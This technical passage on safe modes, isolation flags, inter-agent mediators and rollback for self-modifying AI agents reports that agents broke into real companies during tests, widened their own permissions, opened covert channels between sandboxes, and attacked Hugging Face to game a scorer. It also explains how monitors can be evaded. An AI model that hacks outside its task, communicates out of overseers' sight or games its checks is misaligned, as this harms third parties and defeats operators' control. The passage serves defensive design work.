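Applied to an agent, the spacecraft pattern gives four states, with a short list of permitted moves between them:

| From | To | Cause | Who can make the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Safe | A failed check, an unexplained change, a missed check-in or a request | The protected core, an operator or the agent |
| Safe | Trial | An operator accepts the diagnosis and the repair | An operator |
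| Trial | Normal | A set period passes without a new trigger | The protected core |
| Trial | Safe | Any trigger | The protected core, an operator or the agent |
| Safe | Stopped | Safe mode itself fails, or nobody responds for too long | The protected core or an operator |

An agent may ask to enter safe mode, for example when it notices its tools behaving oddly, but it cannot take itself out. If it could, a corrupted agent would be able to declare itself repaired and leave. A timer should not end safe mode either, because it would return the agent to work even if nobody had repaired it.

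The core can store a fingerprint of the program it last admitted to detect an unexplained change. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file's contents, and in practice any edit to the file produces a different code. If the running program's fingerprint differs from the stored one, something has changed the program without going through the guardian.

The check-in is the agent's version of the command-loss timer. It has to come from the operator's side, because a signal from the agent shows only that the agent is running. An agent can do a lot of damage in an hour, so the limit should probably be minutes, whereas spacecraft can wait for days. A short limit causes false alarms. If the operator's system sends a check-in every minute and 1% are lost at random, a core that reacts to a single miss would put the agent into safe mode about 14 times a day. Waiting for three misses in a row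 would reduce this to about once in two years, but would let the agent run unsupervised for two minutes longer. This calculation assumes that losses are independent, which is wrong during a network outage, when all check-ins are lost. But an outage also prevents the operator from reaching the agent, so safe mode is a sensible response.

On entry, the protected core makes these changes:

- It refuses every self-edit, which in Exo's notation means that the guardian G returns 0 for all proposals.
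- It closes the network, except for the operator's channel and, where the model runs on another company's computers, the connection to the model.
- It makes files read-only, apart from a small area for diagnostic output.
- It revokes the agent's credentials. Removing them from the sandbox is not enough, because a program may already have copied them.
- It holds back messages to and from other agents.

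Logging, diagnostic tools and the operator's channel stay on. The logs have to go to storage the agent cannot edit, and the operator's channel needs its own credential, or revoking the agent's credentials would lock the operator out too.

A designer also has to decide whether the language model keeps running in safe mode. Without it, safe mode consists of ordinary programs that compare files, search logs and run fixed tests. These are predictable but less able to find an unfamiliar fault. If the model stays on, the agent can help explain what went wrong, but the explanation comes from the component that may be at fault. It is reasonable to run the ordinary programs first and let an operator switch the model on if those find nothing.

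Making safe mode easy to enter creates two problems. Anyone who can trigger it, for instance by sending input that makes a check fail, can stop the agent from working. Limiting who can supply input to a check helps with this. Operators who see too many false alarms may also loosen the triggers until safe mode never starts. The three-miss rule is one way to reduce that risk.

### What makes an isolation flag work

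If the flag that controls an agent's network access is stored in a file the agent can edit, the agent can turn isolation off. An agent without hostile intent may do this while investigating a failed download, because it finds the flag and treats it as a fault to fix. The Dispach agent did something similar when it widened its own list of permitted locations.

The core should therefore hold the original flag, let only an operator or the core's own triggers change it, and record the time and cause of each change. The agent can have a read-only copy, which is useful because an agent that knows it is isolated has less reason to try to repair the connection.

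The enforcer is the component that opens or blocks connections. It has to read the original flag, since checking the agent's copy brings the problem back. It also has to reread the flag often enough while the agent runs, or a change will have no effect until the next restart. Connections opened before the change may stay open, so the enforcer has to close those too.

The flag may also be missing, unreadable or misspelled. Two versions of the same rule then give opposite results:

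- Block the network if the flag is set to "isolated".
- Open the network only if the flag is set to "open".

The two rules behave identically when the flag is valid. If the file is missing, the upper rule leaves the network open and the lower one keeps it closed. The lower rule fails closed, meaning it falls back to the more restrictive state when a check hits an error or returns no result. A stricter version also requires the value to have a valid operator signature and a recent date, so an old copy of an "open" flag cannot reopen the network.

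A system that fails closed stops service whenever its storage has a fault. This is only annoying for an agent that drafts reports, but an agent that controls a building's heating or a hospital's schedule needs a restricted state that keeps its basic service running. Designers have to work out which state is safe for each function.

### Instruction, harness and operating system

An operator can enforce a limit by writing it into the model's prompt, building it into the harness, or having the operating system or a virtual machine impose it. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and the software that runs it controls its files and network from outside.

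| Enforced by | How it works | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The prompt tells the model what to avoid | Any forbidden action that the model takes anyway |
| Harness | The program around the model rejects forbidden tool calls | Actions that do not pass through the checked tool |
| Operating system or virtual machine | The system refuses the access, whichever program asks for it | Wrong settings, and flaws in the system itself |

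In Hossain and Mahmud's tests of Dispach, written prohibitions failed to stop requests that were phrased in other terms. The check built into the tool worked, but it would not have covered actions taken through a shell. In a self-modifying agent, such a check must also be part of the protected core.

An operating system can apply the limit to the shell and to every program started from it. NVIDIA's *What Is the Best Open-Source Stack for Running Self-Evolving AI Assistants* (2026) describes NemoClaw, a package for agents that write and revise their own code. NemoClaw confines the agent with three Linux features. Landlock limits which files a program can reach, and seccomp limits which requests it can make to the kernel, the central part of the operating system. A network namespace gives the program a separate view of the network, with only the connections the operator provides. The agent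 can contact only approved addresses, its calls to the model go through a gateway, and it cannot change the security rules.

NVIDIA makes these claims about its own product and gives no test results to support them. Its claim that even an agent under an attacker's influence cannot save credentials in its memory is too strong. Before each tool call, NemoClaw scans what the agent is about to write to its memory or work files and blocks anything that matches any of 14 patterns typical of passwords and access keys. This reduces the risk, but the scan cannot recognise a secret in another format.

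An approved list also protects less well if it permits too much. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) attributes an incident at the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI to such a list. Even when the settings are good, the system that enforces them can have a flaw. OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to leave their test environment before the Hugging Face attack.

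### Tests that were not isolated

The best-documented isolation failures of 2026 happened without any such flaw. They occurred in tests run by Irregular, the company behind the retraining experiment. Irregular also builds simulated company networks where AI developers measure how well their models can hack. In a typical task, the developer gives the model a fictional scenario and asks it to break into another machine on the network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Developers often switch off a model's usual safeguards to see what it can do without them, so much depends on the network boundary.

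Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, told the model in its prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access. The machines did have internet access, owing to what the company describes as a misunderstanding with Irregular. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. The six runs formed three incidents at three organisations, and each incident involved a different model:

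- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company whose domain had the same name. It extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs the model eventually recognised that the system was real, and it never stopped for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on PyPI, the public registry for software written in Python. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further in.
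- An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run, it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic discovered them in late July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

Meta disclosed a similar case in August. A spokesperson said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Muse Spark model internet access, and that the model then exploited a vulnerability at another company (CNN, quoted in Willison 2026). *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) cites an unnamed source who said the model had also changed that company's internal systems. OpenAI reported that the same kind of error had let its models reach a real website, in an incident separate from the Hugging Face attack.

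Google's case dates from May but became public only in September, when the company confirmed a report in The Wall Street Journal. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*, the Gemini model guessed a password to enter the service of a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It also searched the web for the name, found credentials in public repositories, and used them to enter other companies' systems.

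ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Google's position that the model stopped itself each time and that the company did not need to announce the break-ins because its safety checks had worked as intended. That is generous, since the model had already broken into the three companies when it stopped. The article also contrasts Gemini with Claude, which it says did not stop. This is true of two of Anthropic's three models, but the third, a research model, did stop.

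### What was misconfigured

The common fault was an open network path on machines that should have had none. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a second error. Its engineers chose a company name they believed was fictional, and their initial review missed the real domain. The instructions gave the model the internal addresses to search for the target, and the model stayed there in the vast majority of runs but tried the real domain in a handful.

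Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that the isolation guards "were not set up as they were intended", according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He cited human error and time pressure, as Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. Bloomberg notes that Lahav has disclosed few technical details, so it is unclear which setting was wrong and whether the system failed open because someone left a value out.

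The accounts also differ on how many test scenarios were involved. Irregular traces the issue to one, whereas Anthropic says that its three incidents involved three different scenarios. Irregular's account focuses on the scenario with the matching name, which may explain part of the difference. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that Irregular did not give the total number of incidents.

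The sentence in Anthropic's prompt served as an isolation flag that nothing enforced, and it may have been worse than no flag. Because the model had read that it had no internet access, it could assume that any system it reached was part of the simulation. Early in its run, Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems' date was in 2026. Anthropic considers it possible that a truthful prompt would have changed the model's behaviour, but nobody has published a rerun of the tests with one, so the size of the effect is unknown.

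The models' behaviour was a poor substitute for a closed network. Only the newest of Anthropic's three models stopped, and it had already broken in by then. This might mean that newer models handle such situations better, but the three faced different tasks in an uncontrolled setting, and Anthropic warns against firm conclusions.

### Checking the boundary

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company now asks external testers to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox connects only to the model, and to keep the access keys for that connection outside the sandbox. It also asks them to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox under close supervision. Finally, testers are asked to confirm that the task is solvable, because agents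 that cannot reach their target tend to look for other ways to complete the task.

Anthropic also changed how it words limits. A prompt should give an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claim that there is no access. If the network is misconfigured, the instruction still applies, whereas the claim becomes false and misleads the model. This is an easy improvement, but Dispach's results suggest that it will not stop every attempt.

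For the remaining attempts, Anthropic built a classifier, a model that sorts actions into permitted and suspicious. If an agent tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. By the definitions used here, this is a shutdown with an alarm. A shutdown suits a test because the developer can run the test again, but an agent in the middle of a customer's work would need a safe mode.

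Monitoring of this kind has to find very rare events. Anthropic's six runs among 141,006 were about one in 23,500. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs would have stopped about 1,410 of them to catch those six. Monitoring is particularly hard in hacking tests because, as Irregular points out, legitimate behaviour there already looks like an attack, and the breaches often came after hundreds of steps. Testing the network path before the run takes far fewer resources and would have found the open connection whatever the model did later. Monitoring is still necessary because this test would not catch a model that finds a new flaw during the run.

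Operators cannot close the network for every task. The UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that, in a separate incident, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test that deliberately gave it access. When the network is open, the operator has to rely on narrower limits, such as a list of permitted addresses, and on a monitor that checks the agent's actions against what the task allows.

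When an agent learns from its results and safe mode lowers its score by interrupting its work, changes that avoid triggering safe mode will look like improvements. Anthropic faced a version of this problem in training and modified its classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Excluding interrupted sessions from the scores that guide a self-modifying agent's edits helps, as does keeping the exact triggers out of the material it learns from.

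### When safe mode is itself faulty

Even a safe mode that starts on time can fail if it loads the fault it was meant to contain. If it only replaces the agent's active program with a trusted repair program, the agent's data and environment stay as they were. The repair program may then read a misleading note from memory or run alongside a script that the agent left in the sandbox. Tallam's experiment gives some reason to worry about the memory, because restoring the instructions alone was not enough.

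Safe mode should start with a fresh environment and an empty working memory, much as the Recovery Console ignored the main system's configuration. The old memory has to remain available as evidence. An ordinary program can search it and compare versions without following anything written in it, but a language model receives instructions and data as one text, so anything in the old memory might influence it. An operator who wants a model's help can limit the damage from a poisoned note by using a fresh instance with default instructions and no tools except those for reading and reporting.

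A safe mode can also have bad settings of its own. The Japanese X-ray satellite Hitomi broke apart in March 2016, a few weeks after its launch:

1. Its control system wrongly calculated that the satellite was rotating.
2. The control system used spinning wheels inside the satellite to counter this imaginary rotation, and thereby started a real one.
3. As the wheels neared their limit, the satellite switched to a safe mode that used thrusters to steady it.
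4. The thrusters had the wrong settings. Engineers had changed them in February, after the satellite extended a long instrument arm that altered its balance, and had not tested the new values properly.
5. The thrusters made the satellite spin faster, until its solar panels and the arm broke off.

The switch to safe mode worked as designed. The fault was in settings that the satellite did not need until the emergency.

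An agent's equivalent settings can go out of date even if nobody touches them, and the faults do not show during normal work. The repair program may be set to use a model that the provider has since withdrawn, or the credential for the operator's channel may have expired. A new tool may have its own network connection that is missing from the list of things to switch off.

Operators can check that safe mode works by forcing a test copy of the agent into it at regular intervals and after every change to the agent's tools or settings. The drill should confirm that the operator can still reach the agent, that the logs arrive, that the old credentials no longer work and that a connection to an outside address fails. Operators should also run the connection test on a computer with internet access, where it should succeed, because a broken test program would fail to connect on any machine.

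## Mediated interaction between agents

Safe mode confines one agent, but that agent may have passed its fault to others before safe mode starts. An ordinary message can carry a misleading note or a stolen password, and the recipient may act on it long after the sender is in safe mode. Mediated interaction limits this spread while the agents are still working, because a mediator that none of them can edit checks every message between them and decides whether to deliver it.

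A mediator sits in the path of messages between agents, so the recipient never sees messages the mediator rejects. Like the guardian, it depends on complete mediation, because agents with a second route to each other can bypass it. An orchestrator assigns tasks and collects the results. It is often an agent itself, and the agents it directs may still be able to message each other directly. A monitor reads copies of messages and raises an alarm, but the recipient may already have acted on the message by then.

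### How one agent's text becomes another's instruction

A message from another agent joins the same text as the recipient's own instructions, and the model has to work out from the wording whether to obey it. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) showed how far one message can spread in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents with different jobs. Once the agents had started on a normal task, the researchers sent one of them an instruction designed to make the laboratory's robot cause an explosion.

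In one undefended run, the agent that received the instruction presented it to a colleague as an urgent order for a client. The colleague informed the laboratory's manager, also an agent. The manager told the agent in charge of the robot to prepare the mixture, and that agent ran the code. By then the instruction came from the manager, which gave it authority the original message lacked. The agents had also reworded it at each step, so a filter matching the original text would have missed the later versions.

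Text can also reach a model without anyone sending a message. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* ran on OpenClaw, a free program for personal assistants that keeps an agent's role, operating instructions and user profile in ordinary files. OpenClaw inserts these files into the model's input at every turn, and the agent can edit all of them. If a second agent could write to one of these files, the model would receive the second agent's text at every turn, presented as the operator's instructions and without a sender's name. Changing another agent's settings can also alter its behaviour, even if no text is added. Writing to another agent's memory or settings is therefore a form of communication, and a mediator has to cover it. The simplest arrangement is to let only an agent's own protected core write to its files, so that other agents have to send a request.

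*Agents of Chaos* reports that unsafe practices spread from agent to agent and that people could exploit false identities. Twenty researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to break the agents, which shared chat servers with their owners and, in some cases, with each other. They looked for individual failures and did not estimate how often these occur. The setup also departed from OpenClaw's security advice against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent's chat channels. The findings apply best to operators who connect agents in the same informal way, which is easy to do.

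### The message board at OpenAI

The largest known case of agents communicating without permission is the one behind the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, and the agents were not supposed to communicate. They did share a package store, an internal service from which they could install software without contacting the public internet. OpenAI's technical report and the independent investigation by Wijk and colleagues describe how the store became a message board:

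- On May 12, during training, an agent that lacked a file left a note in the store asking others to upload it. Other agents found notes like this the next day and began to write their own. OpenAI had given the agents a shared credential for the store, so they did not need to break into anything.
- On June 27, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were using the store as an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
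- On July 4, the agents' traffic made the store unavailable. Over the next two days, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work, restricted the requests agents could make, and switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the messages.
- On July 8, a day after the tests resumed, agents found that they could create folders in the new store and write messages in the folder names. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand.

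By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents were trying to trick the program that scored their work. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

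The board let agents do things that none could have done alone. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would give the others useful information. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in, although they recognised it was outside their task. This does not prove that reading the board made them join, because there was no comparable group without a board. Agents also tended to find the board because they were stuck and had large budgets, which may also have made them readier to attack.

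The independent investigation also had limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered and could redact non-public information, and the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as July 7 to 13. The period formally began on June 26, but almost all the transcripts date from July 7 or later. The account of the earlier months therefore comes mostly from OpenAI's own report.

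Agents that are meant to be isolated can still exchange messages through a shared service, even one not designed for messaging, if one agent can make a change that another can detect. In the package store, agents first noticed each other because installing software left visible traces. A shared calendar, error log or folder could work the same way. OpenAI's first repair blocked the known method, but within days the agents found another in the same kind of service.

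It would be safer to give every agent its own copy of the service, or at least its own closed section and credential. Operators can test the separation by placing two agents in supposedly isolated sandboxes and asking one to send a word to the other. Some leakage may remain, since an agent could slow down a shared computer in a pattern that another agent measures. Such channels usually carry little information.

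Giving agents an official channel may not stop them from using unofficial ones. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an approved tool, and it believes this training taught them to look for collaborators even when the tool was off. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

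### One message through a mediator

Suppose a research agent reads a web page and writes to an agent that runs a company's servers: "Version 4 of the image library fixes the crash. Install it and raise your memory limit." A mediator could handle the message as follows.

1. **Sender's identity.** The mediator identifies the sender by a credential kept in the protected core and ignores any name in the text. On OpenAI's board, agents could post under any name, and one impersonated another by accident. On July 13, agents began to sign messages with cryptographic keys, and at least 19 of them sent 429 signed messages. But a signature proved only that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name, and one agent appears to have acted on a signature without checking it. A mediator that issues the identities and does the checking avoids both problems.
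2. **Origin of the content.** The research agent wrote the message, but the advice came from a web page, so the mediator labels it as outside material. Because agents reword what they read, the cautious rule is to label everything an agent writes after reading an outside source. The drawback is that most messages soon carry the label.
3. **Permitted type.** The operator has allowed the research agent to send findings and questions. The first sentence is a finding, but the second is a command, which this agent may not send.
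4. **Authority requested.** Raising the memory limit would change the recipient's settings, which only the operator may approve. The mediator must check this against its own records. In the *Agents of Chaos* case of the disabled email client, the agent did ask for confirmation before the drastic step, but it asked the person who had made the request, who was not its owner.
5. **Rate limit.** The mediator checks how many messages the sender has sent recently and to how many recipients. An unusual burst may mean that the sender is faulty or that something is spreading.
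6. **Log.** The mediator records the message, the labels and its decision in storage that no agent can edit. After an incident, this record shows who received what, which operators also need to find a consistent cut, a set of saved states that fit together.
7. **Delivery or quarantine.** The mediator delivers the finding, marked as information from outside, and quarantines the command until a person has looked at it. If a check fails to give an answer, the mediator fails closed and delivers nothing.

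Most of these steps are lookups that need no language model. The type check needs one if agents write free text, because it involves telling whether a sentence is a finding or a command. If agents fill in a form with fixed fields, a simple program can do this check too.

### LogAct

Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026), in *LogAct*, describe a system built at Meta that has several of these parts. It separates the decision to act from the action, and makes a shared log the only connection between them. Like Exo's history, the log keeps old entries unchanged. Each agent has its own log and consists of four components:

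1. The driver calls the language model and writes the action it proposes into the log.
2. One or more voters read the proposal and write their votes.
3. The decider applies a fixed rule to the votes and writes "commit" or "abort".
4. The executor carries out committed actions and writes down the results.

Every entry has a type, and each component may read and write only certain types. The executor is the component most likely to go wrong because it runs code written by the model, and it may not write votes. Only administrators can change the voting rule. The design calls for the voters and the decider to run on separate infrastructure with their own identities, because an executor that could edit a voter could approve its own actions. The experiments used a weaker arrangement, with the voters and decider in separate processes and the driver alongside the executor.

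Balakrishnan and colleagues tested LogAct on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which an attacker has hidden instructions in the material the agent reads. They compared a model from 2024 with a newer one.

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, no voters | 48.2% | 81.4% | 6.7 s |
| Older model, voter with fixed rules | 1.4% | 49.5% | 10.6 s |
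| Older model, fixed rules plus a model that can overrule them | 1.4% | 78.4% | 12.2 s |
| Newer model, no voters | 0% | 91.8% | 13.3 s |

The fixed rules stopped nearly all attacks but also blocked much legitimate work. A second voter, a language model that could approve what the rules had rejected, recovered most of that work. The full setup took 82% longer than the unprotected agent.

The 1.4% is weak evidence about new attacks, because the researchers derived the rules by having a model study the unprotected agent's runs on this same test. The newer model did better without any voters, though it came out after AgentDojo and may have been trained on it. In the arrangement with two voters, one approval is enough, so an attacker who can fool the model voter does not need to get past the rules. The test did not expose this weakness. Requiring both approvals would remove it, but the system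 would then block at least as much legitimate work as the rules alone did.

In the attacks that still succeeded, the agent gave a harmful answer without taking any action, so the voters had nothing to vote on. This gap is more serious when agents interact than in tests of single agents, because one agent's answer may be the next agent's input.

LogAct also lets agents write entries called mail to each other's logs. Sending mail is an action, so the sender's voters can block it, and the recipient's voters can block any action the recipient attempts after receiving it. But the mail itself goes to the recipient's driver without a vote or any other check on arrival, and it can change what the recipient does next. LogAct is therefore closer to a mediator between an agent and the world than to one between agents, though a voter for incoming mail looks like a natural extension. Balakrishnan and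 colleagues focus on single agents and leave the rules for coordinating several to later work.

In the one experiment with a group, six agents added type annotations (labels for the kind of data a piece of code handles) to a large program, while a supervising agent read their logs and sent them useful information. The group completed 17% more work and used 41% less text than the same six agents without a supervisor. The supervisor was an orchestrator, since it did not block anything. Still, the result shows that routing information through a central point can save work, mostly because the agents stopped solving the same problems separately.

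### Links and spread

Suppose 1,200 agents, about as many as used OpenAI's board, can all message each other directly. The number of pairs is

1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400

With a mediator, each of the 1,200 agents needs only one link. Adding another agent adds one link, compared with 1,200 possible pairs in a direct network. An operator can give all the links the same settings and check them automatically, and can cut off a suspect agent by closing its link. However, the number of messages stays the same, and the mediator has to process them all.

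A mediator can also stop a harmful instruction from spreading without catching every copy. Suppose each agent that adopts the instruction passes it to c = 5 agents that have not seen it, and each of these adopts it with probability p = 0.3. The average number of new cases per agent is

R = c · p = 5 × 0.3 = 1.5

Because R is above 1, the instruction tends to spread. After ten rounds, a single case leads on average to about 58 new ones in that round alone. If the mediator blocks a share b = 0.4 of the harmful messages, the figure becomes

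R = c · p · (1 − b) = 5 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.9

Each round is now smaller than the last on average, and the instruction dies out. Any blocking rate above one third would have this effect, since 1.5 × (1 − 1/3) = 1. The operator could get the same result without reading any messages by limiting each agent to three new recipients, because 3 × 0.3 is also 0.9.

This is less reassuring than it sounds for three reasons. First, when R is 0.9, an instruction still reaches ten agents on average before it dies out, counting the first (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10). In the simulated laboratory, it only had to reach the agent in charge of the robot. Second, if each agent's adoption is independent of the others, about 32% of outbreaks die out by chance even when R is 1.5, so a few harmless trials do not show that a defence works. Third, the blocking rate may fall over time, because agents reword the instruction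 as they pass it on and the filter will catch some versions less often.

On a message board, one message can reach every agent. With 533 agents and the same adoption probability of 0.3, one post would win over about 160 agents on average (532 × 0.3). The mediator would have to block more than 99% of such posts to bring that average below 1. Limiting who can reach whom therefore matters at least as much as the quality of the filter, and a mediator should let only the few agents that need it broadcast to hundreds of others.

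### The cost to collaboration

If the mediator can recognise harmful messages, it can block 40% of them with little disruption to the agents' cooperation. Otherwise, it has to block 40% of all messages, and the agents will struggle to work together. Peigné and colleagues measured a similar trade-off between security and cooperation in the laboratory, with defences inside the agents instead of a mediator.

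The researchers tried two kinds of defence. One was a safety instruction in the prompt. The other, which they called a vaccine, was a false memory of receiving a malicious request and handling it safely. Each had a passive version, in which the agent only refused, and an active version, in which it also acted to stop the spread. To measure cooperation, the researchers gave agents odd but harmless requests and counted how many they followed. The table shows averages over five OpenAI models.

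| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Odd but harmless requests followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The safety instructions prevented some explosions but made the agents suspicious of harmless requests. With one version of GPT-4o, the active instruction eliminated explosions but cut the share of odd but harmless requests that agents followed from 91.7% to 16.7%. On average, the vaccines did not make agents less likely to follow such requests. The paper's summary that defences tend to reduce collaboration therefore applies to the instructions but not the vaccines, and the trade-off looks avoidable.

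The evidence is limited, though. Each figure for explosions comes from 180 runs, so differences of two or three points between defences could be due to chance. Willingness to follow an odd request is only a rough measure of how well a group works together. The models date from 2024, the attacks were simple, and there was only one scenario.

Both defences consist of text in the agent's prompt or memory, so a self-modifying agent that can edit these may remove the defence, for example while tidying up old notes. To prevent this, the text would have to be in the protected core, where the harness adds it to the model's input at every turn. A mediator has the advantage of already being outside the agent, but evaluating it requires the same two measurements of the harm it stops and the harmless messages it blocks.

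### Delay, failure and deception

A mediator can become a bottleneck, more because of the delay it adds than the volume of messages it must check. The 70,000 messages and files on OpenAI's board over about five days come to roughly ten a minute, which a simple program can check easily and a few copies of a language model could read. But agents that work in long chains of questions and answers have to wait for the mediator at every step. LogAct limits the delay by calling its model voter only when the fixed rules have rejected an action. A mediator can similarly let routine messages through on simple checks and save slower checks for unusual cases.

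A mediator is also a single point of failure. If it fails closed, all communication stops. Operators can reduce this risk by running several copies. This is easiest when the mediator applies fixed rules to a shared record, as LogAct's decider does, because copies running at the same time then reach the same result.

A takeover of the mediator is worse than a breakdown, because whoever controls it can read every message and send false ones. The danger is realistic, since in June agents gained administrator rights over OpenAI's package store, the one service they all shared, and a mediator would be just as central. The mediator should therefore be a small program that never runs code from agents. If each agent's protected core also signs outgoing messages and checks incoming ones, a corrupted mediator can still read and withhold messages but cannot forge them. OpenAI concluded from the incident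 that no single control is fully reliable, and it recommends several independent ones for each security goal.

The hardest problem is that a mediator that judges what messages mean can get them wrong. If it uses a language model, a message can contain instructions aimed at that model. Messages may also be hard to understand. Those on OpenAI's board were strings of abbreviations such as "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". Wijk and colleagues often saw agents immediately understand messages that seemed to lack the necessary context, perhaps because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. A mediator without that shared background may miss what the recipient understands. Agents can also split a harmful instruction into several messages that each look harmless, or hide it in a file. The agents on the board sent more than 5,800 files, most of them compressed and cut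 into pieces, averaging about 179 pieces per file.

Restricting the form of messages helps more here than using a more capable reader to check them. If a status report can take only four values, each report carries at most two bits of information. Agents could still agree on a code, but sending a 1,000-character text at eight bits per character would take 4,000 reports, or more than two weeks at ten reports an hour.

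Agents that write software together cannot work this way, because they have to send each other code and explanations. For them, it matters more to check what the recipient tries to do after reading a message. OpenAI ran the action reviewer from its coding product over records of the Hugging Face attack and reports that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. The result is preliminary, and the agents in those records were not trying to get past a reviewer.

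## Snapshots and undo for a single agent

Safe mode and a mediator can keep a fault from doing more harm, but they don't undo changes the agent has already made. To undo those, an operator needs a snapshot, a saved copy of chosen parts of the agent's state. A rollback returns the agent or its environment to that copy. It restores only what the snapshot covers, which is called the recovery boundary. Anything outside the boundary, such as an overlooked settings file or a sent email, stays as the agent left it.

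### Three places to draw the boundary

The narrowest common snapshot saves only the harness's own records, such as the conversation so far and the agent's progress through its task. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, saves this kind of state. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a snapshot cannot undo what the agent's commands did to the computer. If an agent deletes a folder and the operator restores only the harness's records, the agent forgets the deletion but the folder is still missing.

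A second option is to save the working files. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a system that copies the project folder before any command that might damage it. The broadest option is to save a whole virtual machine. E2B, a sandbox system for agents, saves both the machine's files and its memory, so restoring a snapshot also brings back running programs.

| Boundary | Example | What a rollback restores | What it leaves unchanged |
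|---|---|---|---|
| Harness's records | LangGraph | The conversation and the progress through the task | Files, installed software, running programs |
| Working files | Yan's sandbox | The project folder | Running programs, files elsewhere, the conversation |
| Whole machine | E2B | All files and running programs in the virtual machine | Everything outside the machine |

A wider rollback boundary removes more of the fault but also more good work. It can also destroy evidence if the agent's logs are inside the machine rather than in the protected core. Exo reduces the loss of good work by letting operators roll back code, data and environment separately.

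### Files and programs out of step

Rolling back files and running processes separately can leave them with different versions of the code. Suppose an agent loads a file that calculates invoices into an open Python session, then edits the file and loads the new version. The edit turns out to be wrong, and the operator restores the old file. The session still holds the edited version in memory, so any test the agent runs there checks code that is no longer on the disk.

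Restoring the session but not the edited file is just as bad. The agent then works from its memory of the old text, and its next edit may land in the wrong place.

Dong and colleagues conclude from such mismatches that a snapshot must capture files and running programs at the same moment, but they don't measure how often a mismatch ruins a task. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in *AgentRewind*, using a system that lets an agent return to an earlier point in its task. In their test, the agent completed 62.2% of tasks without the system and 87.8% with it. When the system restored the agent's conversation but not its files, the agent completed 43.9%, fewer than with no rollback.

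DeltaBox takes a snapshot in four steps:

1. The agent finishes an action and waits for the language model's reply. Nothing it runs is halfway through a change.
2. The system makes a frozen copy of the agent's process. The copy shares memory with the original, and only the parts that later change need separate storage. A slower copy to disk runs in the background as a reserve.
3. The file system closes its current top layer to further writing and puts an empty layer above it. Later edits go into the new layer, so the old files stay intact.
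4. The snapshot becomes available for a rollback only when all its parts are in place. A crash halfway through therefore cannot leave a usable-looking snapshot with one part missing.

To roll back, DeltaBox stops the agent, switches back to the old layers and starts a new process from the frozen copy. The new process receives its first command only when both it and the layers are ready.

Dong and colleagues compared this with two systems that save whole virtual machines. In the test, the agent searched for software repairs, trying many approaches and rolling back about 28 times per run.

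| System | Average time to save | Average time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 424.7 ms |

DeltaBox's 10.83 ms of work does not delay the agent, because it runs while the agent waits for the model. If the frozen copy is no longer in memory, restoring from disk takes 9.29 ms. Without a saved process, the system would have to restart the agent and repeat all its earlier actions, which took about 14 seconds. Saving and restoring took up 41.5% of the total running time with E2B, 46.3% with CubeSandbox, and 1 to 2% with DeltaBox.

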